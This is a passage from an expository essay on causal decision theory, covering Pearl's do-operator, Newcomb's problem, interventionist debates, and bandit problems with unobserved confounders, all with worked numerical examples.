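The theorem generalises this argument to any finite number of methods, groups and outcomes. If precedent and absolute continuity of conditionals hold, and Y is independent of Z given X in the records, then Y responds to X by the same rule in the records and after the decision-maker acts. The theorem thus derives what was too strong to assume at the start. The decision-maker must still know how each option would affect their own BMI, but can then predict mortality from the records as if the option were an intervention on BMI.

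Johnston and colleagues justify absolute continuity of conditionals by deriving it from the principle that causal mechanisms are not precisely tuned to one another. The derivation requires causal arrows into BMI from both the practitioner and the hidden variable. Their result therefore still depends on assumptions about causal structure, but not on the assumption that acting is intervening.

### New kinds of action

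The theorem doesn't predict the outcome of an action that has no precedent. If nobody in the records has had a limb removed to lose weight, equal mortality among dieters and surgical patients is no evidence about amputation. The author's disguised science fiction novel also has no precedent, unless somebody has already tried the same trick. Pearl's formula for untried actions applies to some new interventions, but only people who already know the graph can use it.

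It can be hard to tell whether an action is new in the relevant sense, because that depends on a variable that nobody has recorded. For example, a diet with a new name may work just as older diets do, while a familiar diet may be unprecedented for someone with a rare illness.

Even for actions with precedent, the theorem can fail to apply if the hidden variable has no influence on X. Suppose that half the people in the records live with polluted air, and that this is unrelated to which practitioner they consult or what BMI they reach. At a BMI of 25, mortality is 4% with clean air and 8% with polluted air, so it is 6% among each practitioner's clients with that BMI. Somebody moves from the countryside to a clinic in a polluted city and reaches a BMI of 25 there. The records include people with the same BMI and the same air, and the required independence holds in the records, but this person's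 risk is 8%, not 6%. The standard formula correctly gives 6% for do(BMI = 25), since an ideal intervention would leave the air unchanged, but moving to the clinic is not that intervention because it also changes the air. Absolute continuity of conditionals excludes this case because it requires the hidden variable to influence BMI, but we cannot tell from the records whether it does.

The theorem also requires exact independence, but finite data can only show that independence holds approximately. Johnston and colleagues suggest that one might replace precedent with a limit on how far an action can shift the distribution of E and X, or estimate how likely near-coincidences are. They leave open whether either change would produce a useful result.

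For the author, the theorem would be relevant if, in the records, sales did not depend on who wrote a book once its genre was known. The author's identity comes before the choice of genre, so it could take the role of the practitioner. Writers differ in their experience of writing romance, and if this experience affected sales, we would expect some writers' romances to sell better than others'. But to apply the theorem, the author would need a hidden variable that influences genre and covers everything else relevant about writing a romance for the first time, and the records would have to include people who had done so in similar circumstances. Johnston and colleagues do not settle whether such a variable exists. Instead, they propose finding observational data with the right pattern of independence and checking whether the relationship between X and Y is the same in experiments.

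## Treating one's own choice as an intervention

Dawid gives the regime variable no probability distribution, because the decision-maker chooses its value. But the decision-maker's character, history and mood are ordinary causes of that choice. A friend who knew about them could often predict the choice, and a stranger could infer something about them from it. In a randomised trial, a coin or a computer assigns the treatment, so people's circumstances don't influence which treatment they get. When somebody works out what to expect under do(smoke) and then lights a cigarette, their circumstances still influence the choice.

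Pearl distinguishes acts from actions. An act is what a person does as seen by an observer, and it is evidence of its causes. An action is an option the person is still considering and treats as free. In the slides *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, Pearl calls the same medical treatment a "compelled act" when it is an explained reaction and a "free act" when it is a decision. The slides also include a rule, written in verse, that people deciding whether to perform an act should never use the evidence it provides about the motives behind it.

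Suppose that 30% of the people who see a doctor on a given day are seriously ill, compared with 2% of those who stay at home. Nobody can cut their risk of illness from 30% to 2% by staying at home. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, lists avoiding the doctor among the absurd policies that would follow from judging options by P(y | x). The alternative is to choose the x that maximises

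$$EU(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid do(x))\, U(y)$$

where U(y) is the utility of the outcome y. Everybody agrees about the doctor. There is less agreement about whether an agent should always ignore what its own choice is evidence for.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that contains $1,000 and an opaque one that contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes, but nobody can now change the contents. Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

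Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate for people who take one box and 99% accurate for people who take two. An overall accuracy of 99% would not be enough. If 990 people in every 1,000 took one box, a predictor that always forecast one box would be right 99% of the time without being able to tell people apart. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, adds that the agent must know the predictor's accuracy, and that nothing else the agent knows, including how its deliberation is going, should change the figure.

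Conditioning on each choice gives

$$E(\text{money} \mid \text{one box}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$E(\text{money} \mid \text{two boxes}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

For the other calculation we need a graph. In the usual one, the agent's predisposition causes both the choice and the prediction, the prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the choice and the contents together determine the payoff. The predisposition has the same position as the gene in the smoking example. As *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) explains, do(one box) severs the correlation between choice and predisposition, so the probability p that the million is there stays the same whatever the agent does:

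$$E(\text{money} \mid do(\text{one box})) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

$$E(\text{money} \mid do(\text{two boxes})) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000$$

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the value of p, which depends on how likely the agent was to take one box. If that probability is 0.5, then p is 0.5, and taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If it is 0.9, then p is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, and the values are $892,000 and $893,000.

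Evidential decision theorists use the first pair of numbers to choose, and causal decision theorists use the second. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, formulates both theories as rules for maximising expected utility according to the agent's own model of the world. An evidential agent maximises E(U | A = a), and a causal agent maximises E(U(a)), where U(a) is the utility that would result if an external intervention set the act A to a.

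Each side can point to a fact about the players. If 500 people take one box and 500 take two, the expected total winnings are $495 million for the one-boxers and $5.5 million for the two-boxers. Yet each one-boxer passed up $1,000, and taking it would not have emptied the other box.

The conflict arises even with a predictor barely better than chance, because conditioning favours one box whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%. Neal argues that a predictor could reach this accuracy using ordinary statistical patterns and present-day technology, so the problem could actually arise. Neal also argues that taking both boxes is the right choice in such realistic cases.

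### One rule of choice and two descriptions of the act

Meek and Glymour, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argue that much of this debate is misplaced. They propose that both camps could follow the same rule: choose the option with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it. The camps disagree about whether to condition on the event E that the agent takes both boxes or on an event I, an action to bring about E.

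The event I works like the extra node that Pearl added to causal graphs, so by the causal Markov condition it is independent of everything that isn't downstream of the choice, including the contents of the opaque box. An agent that conditions on I finds that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, while an agent that conditions on E finds that it is worth $979,000 less.

According to a passage quoted in Stern's *The Chances of Choices*, causal decision theorists and their critics give different advice because they disagree about whether an action is an intervention, not about the principles of rational choice. If so, they disagree about what happens causally when somebody decides.

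In Newcomb's problem, the facts seem to favour the evidential side. An agent that believes it is intervening must believe that the predictor cannot predict its choice, although the predictor is right about 99% of people and the agent has no reason to think itself an exception. Stern describes how a defender of taking two boxes could suggest that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention, and that norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. The agent should then admit that it is probably not making a genuine choice, but decide as if it were. This is consistent, but the agent would be planning for a situation that it thinks is very unlikely, and an agent that mainly wants the money would need a further reason to do that.

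In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock (2015) extends the proposal that causal decision theory is about interventions to "exotic" situations, such as those with crystal balls or time travellers. He also defends what he calls causal decision metatheory. As Stern describes it in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, a decision-maker should use a causal model to state explicitly their causal assumptions and the question they are asking. In Newcomb's problem, "How much should I expect if I intervene to take both boxes?" and "How much should an observer expect me to have, having seen me take both?" are different questions, and each has a correct answer. Distinguishing them prevents confusion, but it doesn't determine which answer the agent should act on.

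Crystal balls cause trouble even for an agent that is sure it is intervening. In Stern's example, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause this, and so can a genetic condition that is more dangerous for the baby. She would slightly dislike smoking. Suppose that 10% of babies have the condition, and that the probability of low birthweight is 0.6 with the condition, 0.3 with smoking alone and 0.05 with neither. Once she takes the oracle's news into account, the probability of the condition is

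$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 0.18$$

if she intervenes to smoke, and

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.57$$

if she intervenes not to. Smoking has no influence on the baby's genes, but it would provide a less alarming explanation of the low weight. Low weight is a common effect of smoking and the condition, so conditioning on it opens a path between them. An agent that follows Glymour and Meek's rule would therefore have a reason to smoke that no causal decision theorist would accept.

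Stern proposes that she treat the news as though somebody had set the baby's weight from outside. The probability of the condition is then 0.10 whether she smokes or not, so she has no reason to smoke. But this means ignoring, when she decides, real information about her baby that she got from the oracle.

### Whether do(A) is an event

Glymour and Meek's proposal requires conditioning on an event, but Hitchcock, who wrote the encyclopedia article on causal models, denies that do(X = x) is an event. Stern agrees that P(y | do(x)) is not a true conditional probability.

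Adding a node for interventions provides an event to condition on, but that event also needs a probability above zero, because P(Y | I) is P(Y and I) divided by P(I). Stern says that Glymour and Meek treat the ordinary distribution as one in which nobody is intervening, which gives every intervention a probability of zero. To "condition" on an intervention is then to suppose something the agent is certain isn't happening, which an evidential decision theorist would not recognise as conditioning on the act.

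There is also a practical reason to keep interventions out of the list of events. Pearl (2013), in *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, a chapter of *Causality*, argues that the main role of causal models is to evaluate actions that the model's builders did not anticipate. Nobody can assign probabilities to actions they haven't thought of.

Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, defends a conditional reading. Huber distinguishes between learning that X = x is true and learning that somebody has made it true. In the second case, one should condition on x within each possible setting of the background variables, then average the results, using the probabilities that those settings had before:

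$$P_x(v) = \sum_u P(v \mid x, u)\, P(u)$$

Ordinary conditioning on x would use the weights P(u | x) instead. Huber concludes that at least one version of causal decision theory is a kind of evidential decision theory that uses all the agent's evidence. This evidence often includes the information that the agent brings about the act "all by herself".

We can apply the formula to Newcomb's problem by letting u be the agent's predisposition. Suppose that half of all people are predisposed to take one box and half to take two, that everyone follows their predisposition, and that the predictor reads it correctly 99% of the time. Under do(two boxes), the probability of the million should be 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. The 0.99 in this sum is the probability of the million for people who are predisposed to take one box but take two. There are no such people, so the conditional probability is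 undefined. Huber mentions this difficulty and says that one can always consult the causal model. The model does contain the answer, because in it the prediction depends on the predisposition and not on the act.

Huber has shown that, given a causal model, interventional probabilities can be written as weighted averages of conditional ones. Causal knowledge therefore enters twice, in the choice of weights and in the terms that the probabilities leave undefined. The formula does not determine whether an agent has evidence that it alone brings about its act, and Glymour and Meek's two camps disagree about this.

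### Determined choices and muscle spasms

Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* raises three objections to the claim that agents should treat their choices as interventions. One is that there may be no intervention available. A predictor could be fallible because it reads people's predispositions imperfectly, even though those predispositions fully determine people's choices. In that case nothing else influences the choice, so no independent cause could set it to a different value.

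The agent still faces a decision in this case, because it doesn't know what it will do and has to weigh the options to find out. Schwarz points out that many people study decision theory in order to program artificial agents, and that almost nobody thinks a robot's choices are free of prior causes. A theory that applied only to undetermined choices would be of no use to them.

This objection doesn't affect Pearl's operator, which doesn't require an independent cause, just as it didn't require a way into Cartwright's sealed device. But Glymour and Meek do need a real event, because they want the agent to condition on it.

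Schwarz next objects that an available intervention may be the wrong kind of event. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make it take one box or two, whatever its predisposition. Such a fluctuation fixes the choice and is independent of the prediction, so it meets the technical definition of an intervention. If the agent evaluates two-boxing by conditioning on do(two boxes), it asks how much money to expect if its arm jerks towards both boxes. But the agent has no control over these fluctuations, and they need not even be sensitive to its beliefs or desires.

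The spasm does give the causal decision theorist's numbers, because it has the same effect on the payoff as a deliberate choice and no effect on the prediction. But it undermines Glymour and Meek's explanation of why those numbers should matter, which is that deciding is a kind of intervening. None of the interventions in this example is a decision by the agent.

### How uncertainty restores a spurious correlation

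Schwarz takes the remaining objection from Stern. It applies even if an agent is certain that its choice is an intervention and that the intervention does not influence the outcome.

Suppose that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and that the agent knows this but is unsure of its chances of intervening to smoke and of getting cancer. It gives equal credence to two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂. Both chances are 0.9 under H₁ and 0.1 under H₂, and the two events are independent under each hypothesis. The table divides the agent's credence into 1,000 equal parts.

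| Hypothesis | Intervention | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | Smoke | 405 | 45 |
| H₁ | Don't smoke | 45 | 5 |
| H₂ | Smoke | 5 | 45 |
| H₂ | Don't smoke | 45 | 405 |

Before deciding, the agent has a credence of (405 + 45 + 5 + 45) / 1,000 = 0.5 that it will get cancer. If it conditions on intervening to smoke, only the two "Smoke" rows remain, and its credence rises to 410 / 500 = 0.82. If it conditions on intervening not to smoke, its credence falls to 90 / 500 = 0.18. Within each hypothesis, smoking makes no difference to the chance of cancer, but a decision to smoke would be evidence for H₁, and cancer is likely under H₁. An agent that acted on this would avoid cigarettes because of a spurious correlation, which is the mistake the appeal to interventions was supposed to prevent.

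Stern uses a different example to argue that the graph need not be missing a common cause. Two meteorologists forecast rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai on the same day. The first gives each event a chance of 0.8, the second gives each a chance of 0.4, and both treat the events as independent. You know that one of them is right but have no idea which, so your credence in bad air is 0.6. When you see rain in New Orleans, you should put more trust in the first meteorologist, and your credence in bad air should rise to 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.67. This is reasonable even if neither event affects the other and they share no cause. The causal Markov condition limits which chances are compatible with a graph, but it doesn't apply directly to the beliefs of someone who is unsure of the chances.

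Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, avoids the problem with a variant of the causal decision theory of David Lewis. As Schwarz writes it out, the agent evaluates an act A by

$$EU(A) = \sum_K Cr(K) \sum_O Cr(O \mid do(A), K)\, V(O)$$

Here K runs over the causal models that the agent thinks possible, the weight Cr(K) is the agent's credence in K before it takes its own choice into account, and V(O) is the value of the outcome O. In the example, the probability of cancer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for either choice, so the spurious reason not to smoke disappears. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues use an expression of the same form for an agent that doesn't know the graph.

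The repair gives up the idea that both camps follow one rule, because the agent no longer maximises expected utility conditional on its option. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to save that idea by restricting what counts as a genuine choice. If every hypothesis gave the agent the same chance of intervening to smoke, doing so would not be evidence for one hypothesis over another. For example, if that chance were 0.5 under both H₁ and H₂, the probability of cancer would still be 0.5 conditional on intervening to smoke.

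Stern considers two conditions that would guarantee this. Under "chance transparency", a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of the chance of each option, and under "chance indifference", only if all the options have equal chances. Chance indifference would also rule out the oracle case. If the woman had an even chance of smoking before she heard the news, the news would raise that chance to 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.105) ≈ 0.76, so she would no longer have a genuine choice.

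But few choices would meet this condition. A lifelong non-smoker who turns down a cigarette was never as likely to accept it as to refuse. If predispositions determine what people do, every choice has a chance of 0 or 1, and none is genuine. Stern doesn't insist that chance indifference is true, and suggests that evidence against it could provide a new argument against causal decision theory from within the interventionist approach.

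### Agents who are unsure whether they are intervening

So far, each agent either believed that it was intervening or believed that it wasn't. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, argues that an agent can reasonably be unsure whether it is intervening, and that agents can fail to intervene in distinct ways. Glymour and Meek's advice covers neither possibility.

A simple way to extend their advice would be to mix the two calculations. If the agent has a credence c that it is intervening, the advantage of one box over two would be

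$$(1 - c) \times 979{,}000 - c \times 1{,}000$$

which is positive unless c is above about 0.999. An agent that was 99% sure that its choice was free of the predisposition would still take one box. The stakes are so unequal that even a slight suspicion of being predictable would settle the matter.

This mixture assumes that the choice isn't evidence about whether the agent is intervening, which can easily be false. Suppose everyone who fails to intervene takes one box, while those who intervene are equally likely to take one or two. Anyone who takes two boxes is then certainly intervening, and anyone who takes one has some reason to doubt that they are. Conditioning on the choice would change c, and the agent would again give weight to what the choice reveals about the agent. Stern concludes that the most natural extension of Glymour and Meek's framework fails, and generalises the 2017 theory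 instead.

### Whether interventions are redundant

Stern's formula averages over causal models with prior credences and also replaces acts with interventions. Schwarz thinks that one of these precautions is enough. In Newcomb's problem, the averaging is sufficient if the agent considers two models with the same graph but different probabilities, one in which the opaque box is full and another in which it is empty. If the box is full, taking only that box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,001,000. If it is empty, they yield nothing and $1,000. Taking both boxes therefore comes out $1,000 ahead whatever weights the agent gives to the two models, and the calculation uses only ordinary conditioning on the act.

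This is roughly the causal decision theory that Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms developed around 1980, with causal models serving as the agent's "dependency hypotheses" about how outcomes depend on its acts. Neal notes that Lewis considered it essential to use unconditional credences in these hypotheses, not credences conditional on the act. Schwarz concludes that causal models are useful for decision theory but the concept of an intervention is redundant there. An agent who accepts this conclusion doesn't have to find an independent cause of its choice, so it doesn't matter if the only one available is a spasm.

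The conclusion is right about interventions as events. An agent can choose as a causal decision theorist would without believing that it is intervening. But the do-operator also describes what an agent should hold fixed when it compares its options, and Schwarz's calculation depends on holding the right things fixed. With the values of the outcomes left out, the calculation is

$$\sum_K P(K)\, P(O \mid A, K)$$

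which is the back-door adjustment, with hypotheses in place of measured variables. The usual requirements therefore apply: the hypotheses must block every path that leads into the act, and none may concern something that the act affects.

The smoking example shows how each requirement can fail. Suppose first that smoking doesn't cause cancer. If the agent's hypotheses are "I carry the gene" and "I don't", it correctly calculates a 0.125 probability of cancer whether it smokes or not. If it has a single hypothesis that describes the whole population, conditioning on smoking gives 0.17 and conditioning on not smoking gives 0.08. Now suppose that smoking causes cancer by leaving tar in the lungs. If the agent divides its credence between hypotheses about how much tar it will have, and keeps the weights fixed, it will miss the harm that smoking does through tar. The agent must already know which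 variables are downstream of smoking to know that its hypotheses should be about genes and not tar.

The do-calculus can also save the agent work. In the front-door case, where nobody can measure the gene, an agent that averages over hypotheses needs a credence for every combination of gene, tar and cancer. The front-door formula shows that these credences can't affect the answer as long as they agree with the graph and the observed rates.

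Schwarz later became more pessimistic about causal models in decision theory. An agent who knows the predictor's success rate might have just one causal model, in which the prediction matches the choice with probability 0.99, and so have no separate hypotheses about the box to average over. The agent's decision can hardly count as an independent influence either, because the agent should be confident that the predictor foresaw it, whatever it is. On this reading, even Stern's theory recommends acting on a spurious correlation by taking only one box. Splitting the model into one where the box is full and one where it is empty restores the advice to take both. The split is justified because the contents of the box are already settled and the choice cannot affect them, though the frequencies of past predictions don't require it.

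### Agents without uncaused choices

Participants in online discussions of Pearl's work have raised a more basic objection to the do-operator. They argue that everything in the physical world has causes, so no real choice corresponds to a node without parents. Agents are part of the world they act on, and only someone outside a system could change a variable without anything in the system having led to the change.

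In his slides on free will, Pearl calls it a "software illusion" that needs a computational explanation, but he doesn't claim that choices are uncaused. He asks what mental activity produces the illusion, how people survive the distortion it causes, and what computational use it has. One possible answer to the last question is that do(x) describes how an agent compares its options while deliberating, which doesn't imply that its eventual choice has no causes.

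Sjölander's equations show how this is possible. The act A has a mechanism in the model, like every other variable. For a causal agent with a model m of the world, the mechanism is

$$A := \operatorname{argmax}_a\, E(U(a);\, m)$$

The agent's act depends on its beliefs, which may have any causes. The only interventions are hypothetical ones that the agent evaluates within m to work out which act is best, and the arrows into A remain in place throughout.

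A satellite navigation system does something similar. Suppose it recommends a back road only when there is a traffic jam on the motorway. A driver who hears the recommendation can infer that there is a jam. But when the system compares the two routes, it has to estimate the journey time on each while holding traffic at the levels in its data. It should not assume a jam on the motorway just because it is evaluating the back road. Its program and data fully determine its output, but it can still evaluate a route that it won't recommend.

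Fundamental physics makes no clear use of causal notions. In *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, Fernandes argues that causal relations correspond to the evidential relations people need when they decide on one thing to achieve another. If this is right, a relation is causal partly because of its connection with deliberation, so the do-operator doesn't misdescribe a physical world in which every choice has causes.

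These replies explain how an agent whose choices have causes can use the do-operator coherently, but they don't prove that it always should. The answer to Pearl's question of whether the distortion is harmless depends on the case. A patient deciding whether to see a doctor loses nothing by ignoring what the choice would indicate about their health. In Newcomb's problem, people who ignore what their choice would indicate about the prediction receive $11,000 on average, while those who take it into account receive $990,000. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewarded a predisposition, which it was too late to acquire by the time of the choice.

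Deliberation also doesn't determine which variable to treat as free. *Decision theory*, a forum post about Pearl's method, lists at least three ways to represent an agent's possible choices in a graph, only one of which is to operate on the node for the single act. An agent could also ask what would happen if its decision rule were different. Since the predictor responds to whatever produces the choice, the amount in the box might then be different too.

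## What is lost when the usual causes of a choice are cut off

Calculations with do(x) leave out whatever would normally have led the agent to its choice. In the smoking example this helped, because the gene made a harmless habit look dangerous. But the causes of an inclination can also affect how well each option would turn out for the person who has it. In that case, an agent that ranks its options only by E[Y | do(x)] can do worse than one that also considers its own inclination.

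### A casino that exploits inclinations

In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) imagine a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. The casino has found that it can predict which machine a gambler will choose from whether the gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. These two factors are independent, and each has a probability of 0.5. The gamblers don't know that these factors influence them. The machines can detect whether a gambler is drunk and adjust the chance of winning accordingly.

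| Gambler | Lights | Preferred machine | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Off | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The four rows are equally likely, so gamblers who follow their inclination win with probability (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.15. Under do(M1) the probability is (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30, and it is the same under do(M2). Gamblers who always play the machine they don't prefer win with probability (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.45.

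The law requires a casino's machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. State inspectors pay random gamblers to play a randomly chosen machine, find a win rate of 30%, and approve the casino, although its ordinary customers win half as often. The inspectors' trial correctly measures the effects of do(M1) and do(M2), but the customers don't choose their machines at random.

The trial shows a 30% win rate on both machines, and watching other customers shows 15% on both, so neither kind of data gives a gambler a reason to prefer one machine. In a second version of the casino, the two kinds of data give opposite rankings. Customers win 40% of the time on M1 and 15% on M2, while a trial gives 35% for M1 and 37.5% for M2. The best policy is again to go against one's inclination, which wins 45% of the time.

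### The payoff of an action for those who were about to do something else

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose that an agent inclined towards x′ should choose the x with the highest value of

$$E[Y_x \mid X = x']$$

Here Y_x is the outcome that would follow if X were set to x, and X = x′ is the choice the agent was about to make. A gambler who prefers M1 is equally likely to be sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking. Their chance of winning is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15 if they play M1 and (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45 if they play M2.

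Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the best policy of this kind is never worse than the best policy that ignores inclination:

$$\max_x \sum_{x'} P(x')\, E[Y_x \mid X = x'] \;\le\; \sum_{x'} P(x') \max_x E[Y_x \mid X = x']$$

The left side is the payoff from choosing one machine for everybody, which is 0.30 in the casino. The right side is the payoff from choosing a machine separately for each inclination, which is 0.45. The two sides are equal when no hidden factor influences both inclination and outcome, because an inclination then carries no information about the payoffs. They can also be equal when it does carry information. In Dawid's headache example, aspirin helped both the people who were going to take it and those who weren't, so knowing their inclination would not have changed the choice.

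This criterion is compatible with Pearl's advice to ignore what an act reveals about its motives. The gambler has the inclination before deciding and holds it fixed while comparing the machines, so the decision to play M2 is not evidence about anything.

The criterion is counterfactual when a single variable, X, represents both the gambler's inclination and their act, because it then needs two mechanisms for X. The usual mechanism determines that this gambler was about to play M1, and a constant then replaces it to determine how they would do on M2. Under do(M2) alone, X equals M2 for everyone, so there are no cases with X = M1 to condition on. If the graph has separate nodes for the inclination and the act, the same number is an ordinary interventional expectation, E[Y | do(act = M2), inclination = M1].

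### Pausing between intention and act

With two machines, a gambler can work out the missing figure from the trial and the customers' win rate. For people who were going to play M2 anyway, do(M2) changes nothing, so their chance of winning is the observed 0.15. Half of all gamblers prefer each machine, so

$$0.30 = 0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times E[Y_{M2} \mid X = M1]$$

and the unknown term is 0.45. With three or more machines, each equation of this kind has at least two unknowns, and the same data are no longer enough.

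An agent can instead measure these values directly. Just before playing, it notes which machine it intends to choose, then picks one at random. It averages its winnings separately for each pair of intended and actual machines. After enough rounds, it plays whichever machine has the highest average for its current intention. If it changes its mind several times before acting, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee count only the final intention.

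The results are a reliable guide only while the inclination has the same causes as before. A gambler who has learned to switch may start to feel inclined towards the machine they expect to end up playing. If that happened every time, switching again would take them back to the machine they first wanted, where they would win 15% of the time.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tested three versions of Thompson sampling in 1,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds each. Thompson sampling is a bandit algorithm that chooses each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best one, given the data so far. The table shows how many fewer wins each version averaged than a player who knows the hidden factors.

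| Version | First casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores inclination | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Treats inclination as an extra observed variable | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Also uses the customers' win rates | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The first figure is about what random play would produce, since random play loses 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 wins per round. Most of the improvement comes from recording the inclination at all. The last version takes its starting estimates for following the inclination from the customers' win rates, so it mainly has to learn what happens when it goes against the inclination. It also favours the machine that looks better early on.

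Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee argue that an inclination differs from an ordinary observed variable because a standard experiment overrides it, whereas the weather, for example, is the same whether or not anybody intervenes. This difference matters little to their learning algorithm, which runs a separate bandit method for each inclination. It matters more when researchers collect the data. The inspectors could have discovered the casino's trick by asking each gambler which machine they wanted before assigning one.

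Acting on the answer may be harder. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) argues that in medicine it is often impossible or unethical to overrule a patient's or doctor's decision. It proposes using records of whether patients complied with their assigned treatment, which also give some information about hidden factors.

An automated system that replaces a human operator also loses the information the operator's intentions would have provided about factors the system can't observe. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee therefore consider hybrid systems that can use the operator's intentions only part of the time, such as a self-driving car that asks for the driver's input during at most 10% of the journey. In simulations of a shop managing its stock, raising the limit from 10% to 90% brought the results close to those of the best policy with no limit.

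### Which counterfactuals an experiment can measure

Researchers used to assume that no experiment could sample from a counterfactual distribution. Shpitser and Pearl (2012, first published in 2007) argued in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* that no experiment could both observe a person taking a treatment and withhold it from them. Recording the person's intention before the treatment avoids this contradiction, since nobody has to both take the treatment and go without it.

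In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) work out how far such methods extend. They assume that each individual can go through each mechanism only once. In the casino, the choice mechanism can run once to produce an inclination, and the payout mechanism can then run once on a different machine, so an experiment can sample X and Y_x together. But finding out whether a gambler who lost on M1 would have won on M2 in the same round would require running the payout mechanism twice, so no experiment can sample Y_M1 and Y_M2 together.

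The general test for whether an experiment can sample several quantities together is to trace everything that goes into producing them. If the same variable appears under two different settings, no experiment can. Otherwise, one can, provided the researcher can control each mechanism's input separately.

Suppose a college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another to screen them for scholarships. An auditor can send both models the same application but change the name, so that one model receives a name suggesting a black applicant and the other a name suggesting a white one. By running each model only once, the auditor learns how the two decisions would combine if the models perceived the applicant's race differently. In simulations, Raghavan and Bareinboim trained 1,000 classifiers to satisfy fairness measures based on ordinary interventions, and nearly half still showed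 a disparity of more than 5% on the counterfactual measure. Classifiers trained on the counterfactual measure almost always met its requirement.

In their other example, someone wants to limit her time on a social media platform that exploits her hidden preferences. She can use either her phone or her computer. She stays within her limit 65% of the time if she follows her inclination, 70% if she picks a device at random, and 75% if she chooses the better device for each inclination. She can also log in on a random device, see which advertisements appear, and then decide which device to use for the evening. If she bases that decision on both her inclination and the advertisements, she stays within her limit 80% of the time. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that, for bandit problems with this structure, no strategy based on measurable counterfactuals does better.

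*Counterfactual Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2026) expands an agent's options beyond ordinary interventions by letting it send different values of the same variable to different mechanisms. In the paper's clinical example, a doctor reads a patient's own description of their health while an AI tool receives a reworded version. The best of these options is never worse than the best ordinary intervention, because the agent can still send the same value to every mechanism. In one of the paper's models, setting one variable to its best value succeeds about 24% of the time, while sending a different value of that variable to one mechanism succeeds more than 80% of the time. An ordinary intervention that also sets a second variable exceeds 80% too, so the gain in this model is over setting the first variable alone.

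Data from such experiments can also help to calculate other counterfactuals. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, extend the theory of identification to accept these data as input. There are some counterfactuals that no experiment can measure, but *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) points out that they can still have a definite meaning. For example, a structural causal model of the casino gives a definite probability that a gambler who lost on M1 would have won on M2, though nobody can replay the round to check it.

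### When it is best to leave a system alone

In the casino, the correlation between inclination and hidden factors hurts the gambler. In other systems, good outcomes depend on such a correlation, and an intervention destroys it.

*Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) describes a computer that works most of the time but sometimes freezes. Its owner knows nothing about repairs and has no repair shop nearby. The owner should leave it alone, because that won't affect the probability that it works, while tampering with it will lower that probability.

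Vassend's formal version has a part X that responds to another part U, and a good outcome that occurs only when the two match. For illustration, say that U is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and that X matches it 90% of the time. If nobody interferes, the probability of a good outcome is 0.9. The intervention do(X = 1) cuts the arrow from U to X, so the parts match only when U happens to be 1:

$$P(\text{good} \mid do(X = 1)) = P(U = 1) = 0.5$$

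The result for do(X = 2) is the same. *Structural Causal Bandits* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) gives a more extreme example, in which the undisturbed system always succeeds and any intervention on X reduces its success rate to one half.

### Whether evidential decision theory can explain this

Vassend argues that evidential decision theory cannot accept both of the owner's reasons. It represents the influence of an act by conditioning on it, so the first reason becomes P(good | leave alone) = P(good), and the second becomes P(good | set X) < P(good) for either value of X. But P(good) is an average over the options, weighted by how likely the agent is to choose each. If the agent leaves the system alone with probability 0.8 and otherwise sets X, then

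$$P(\text{good}) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$$

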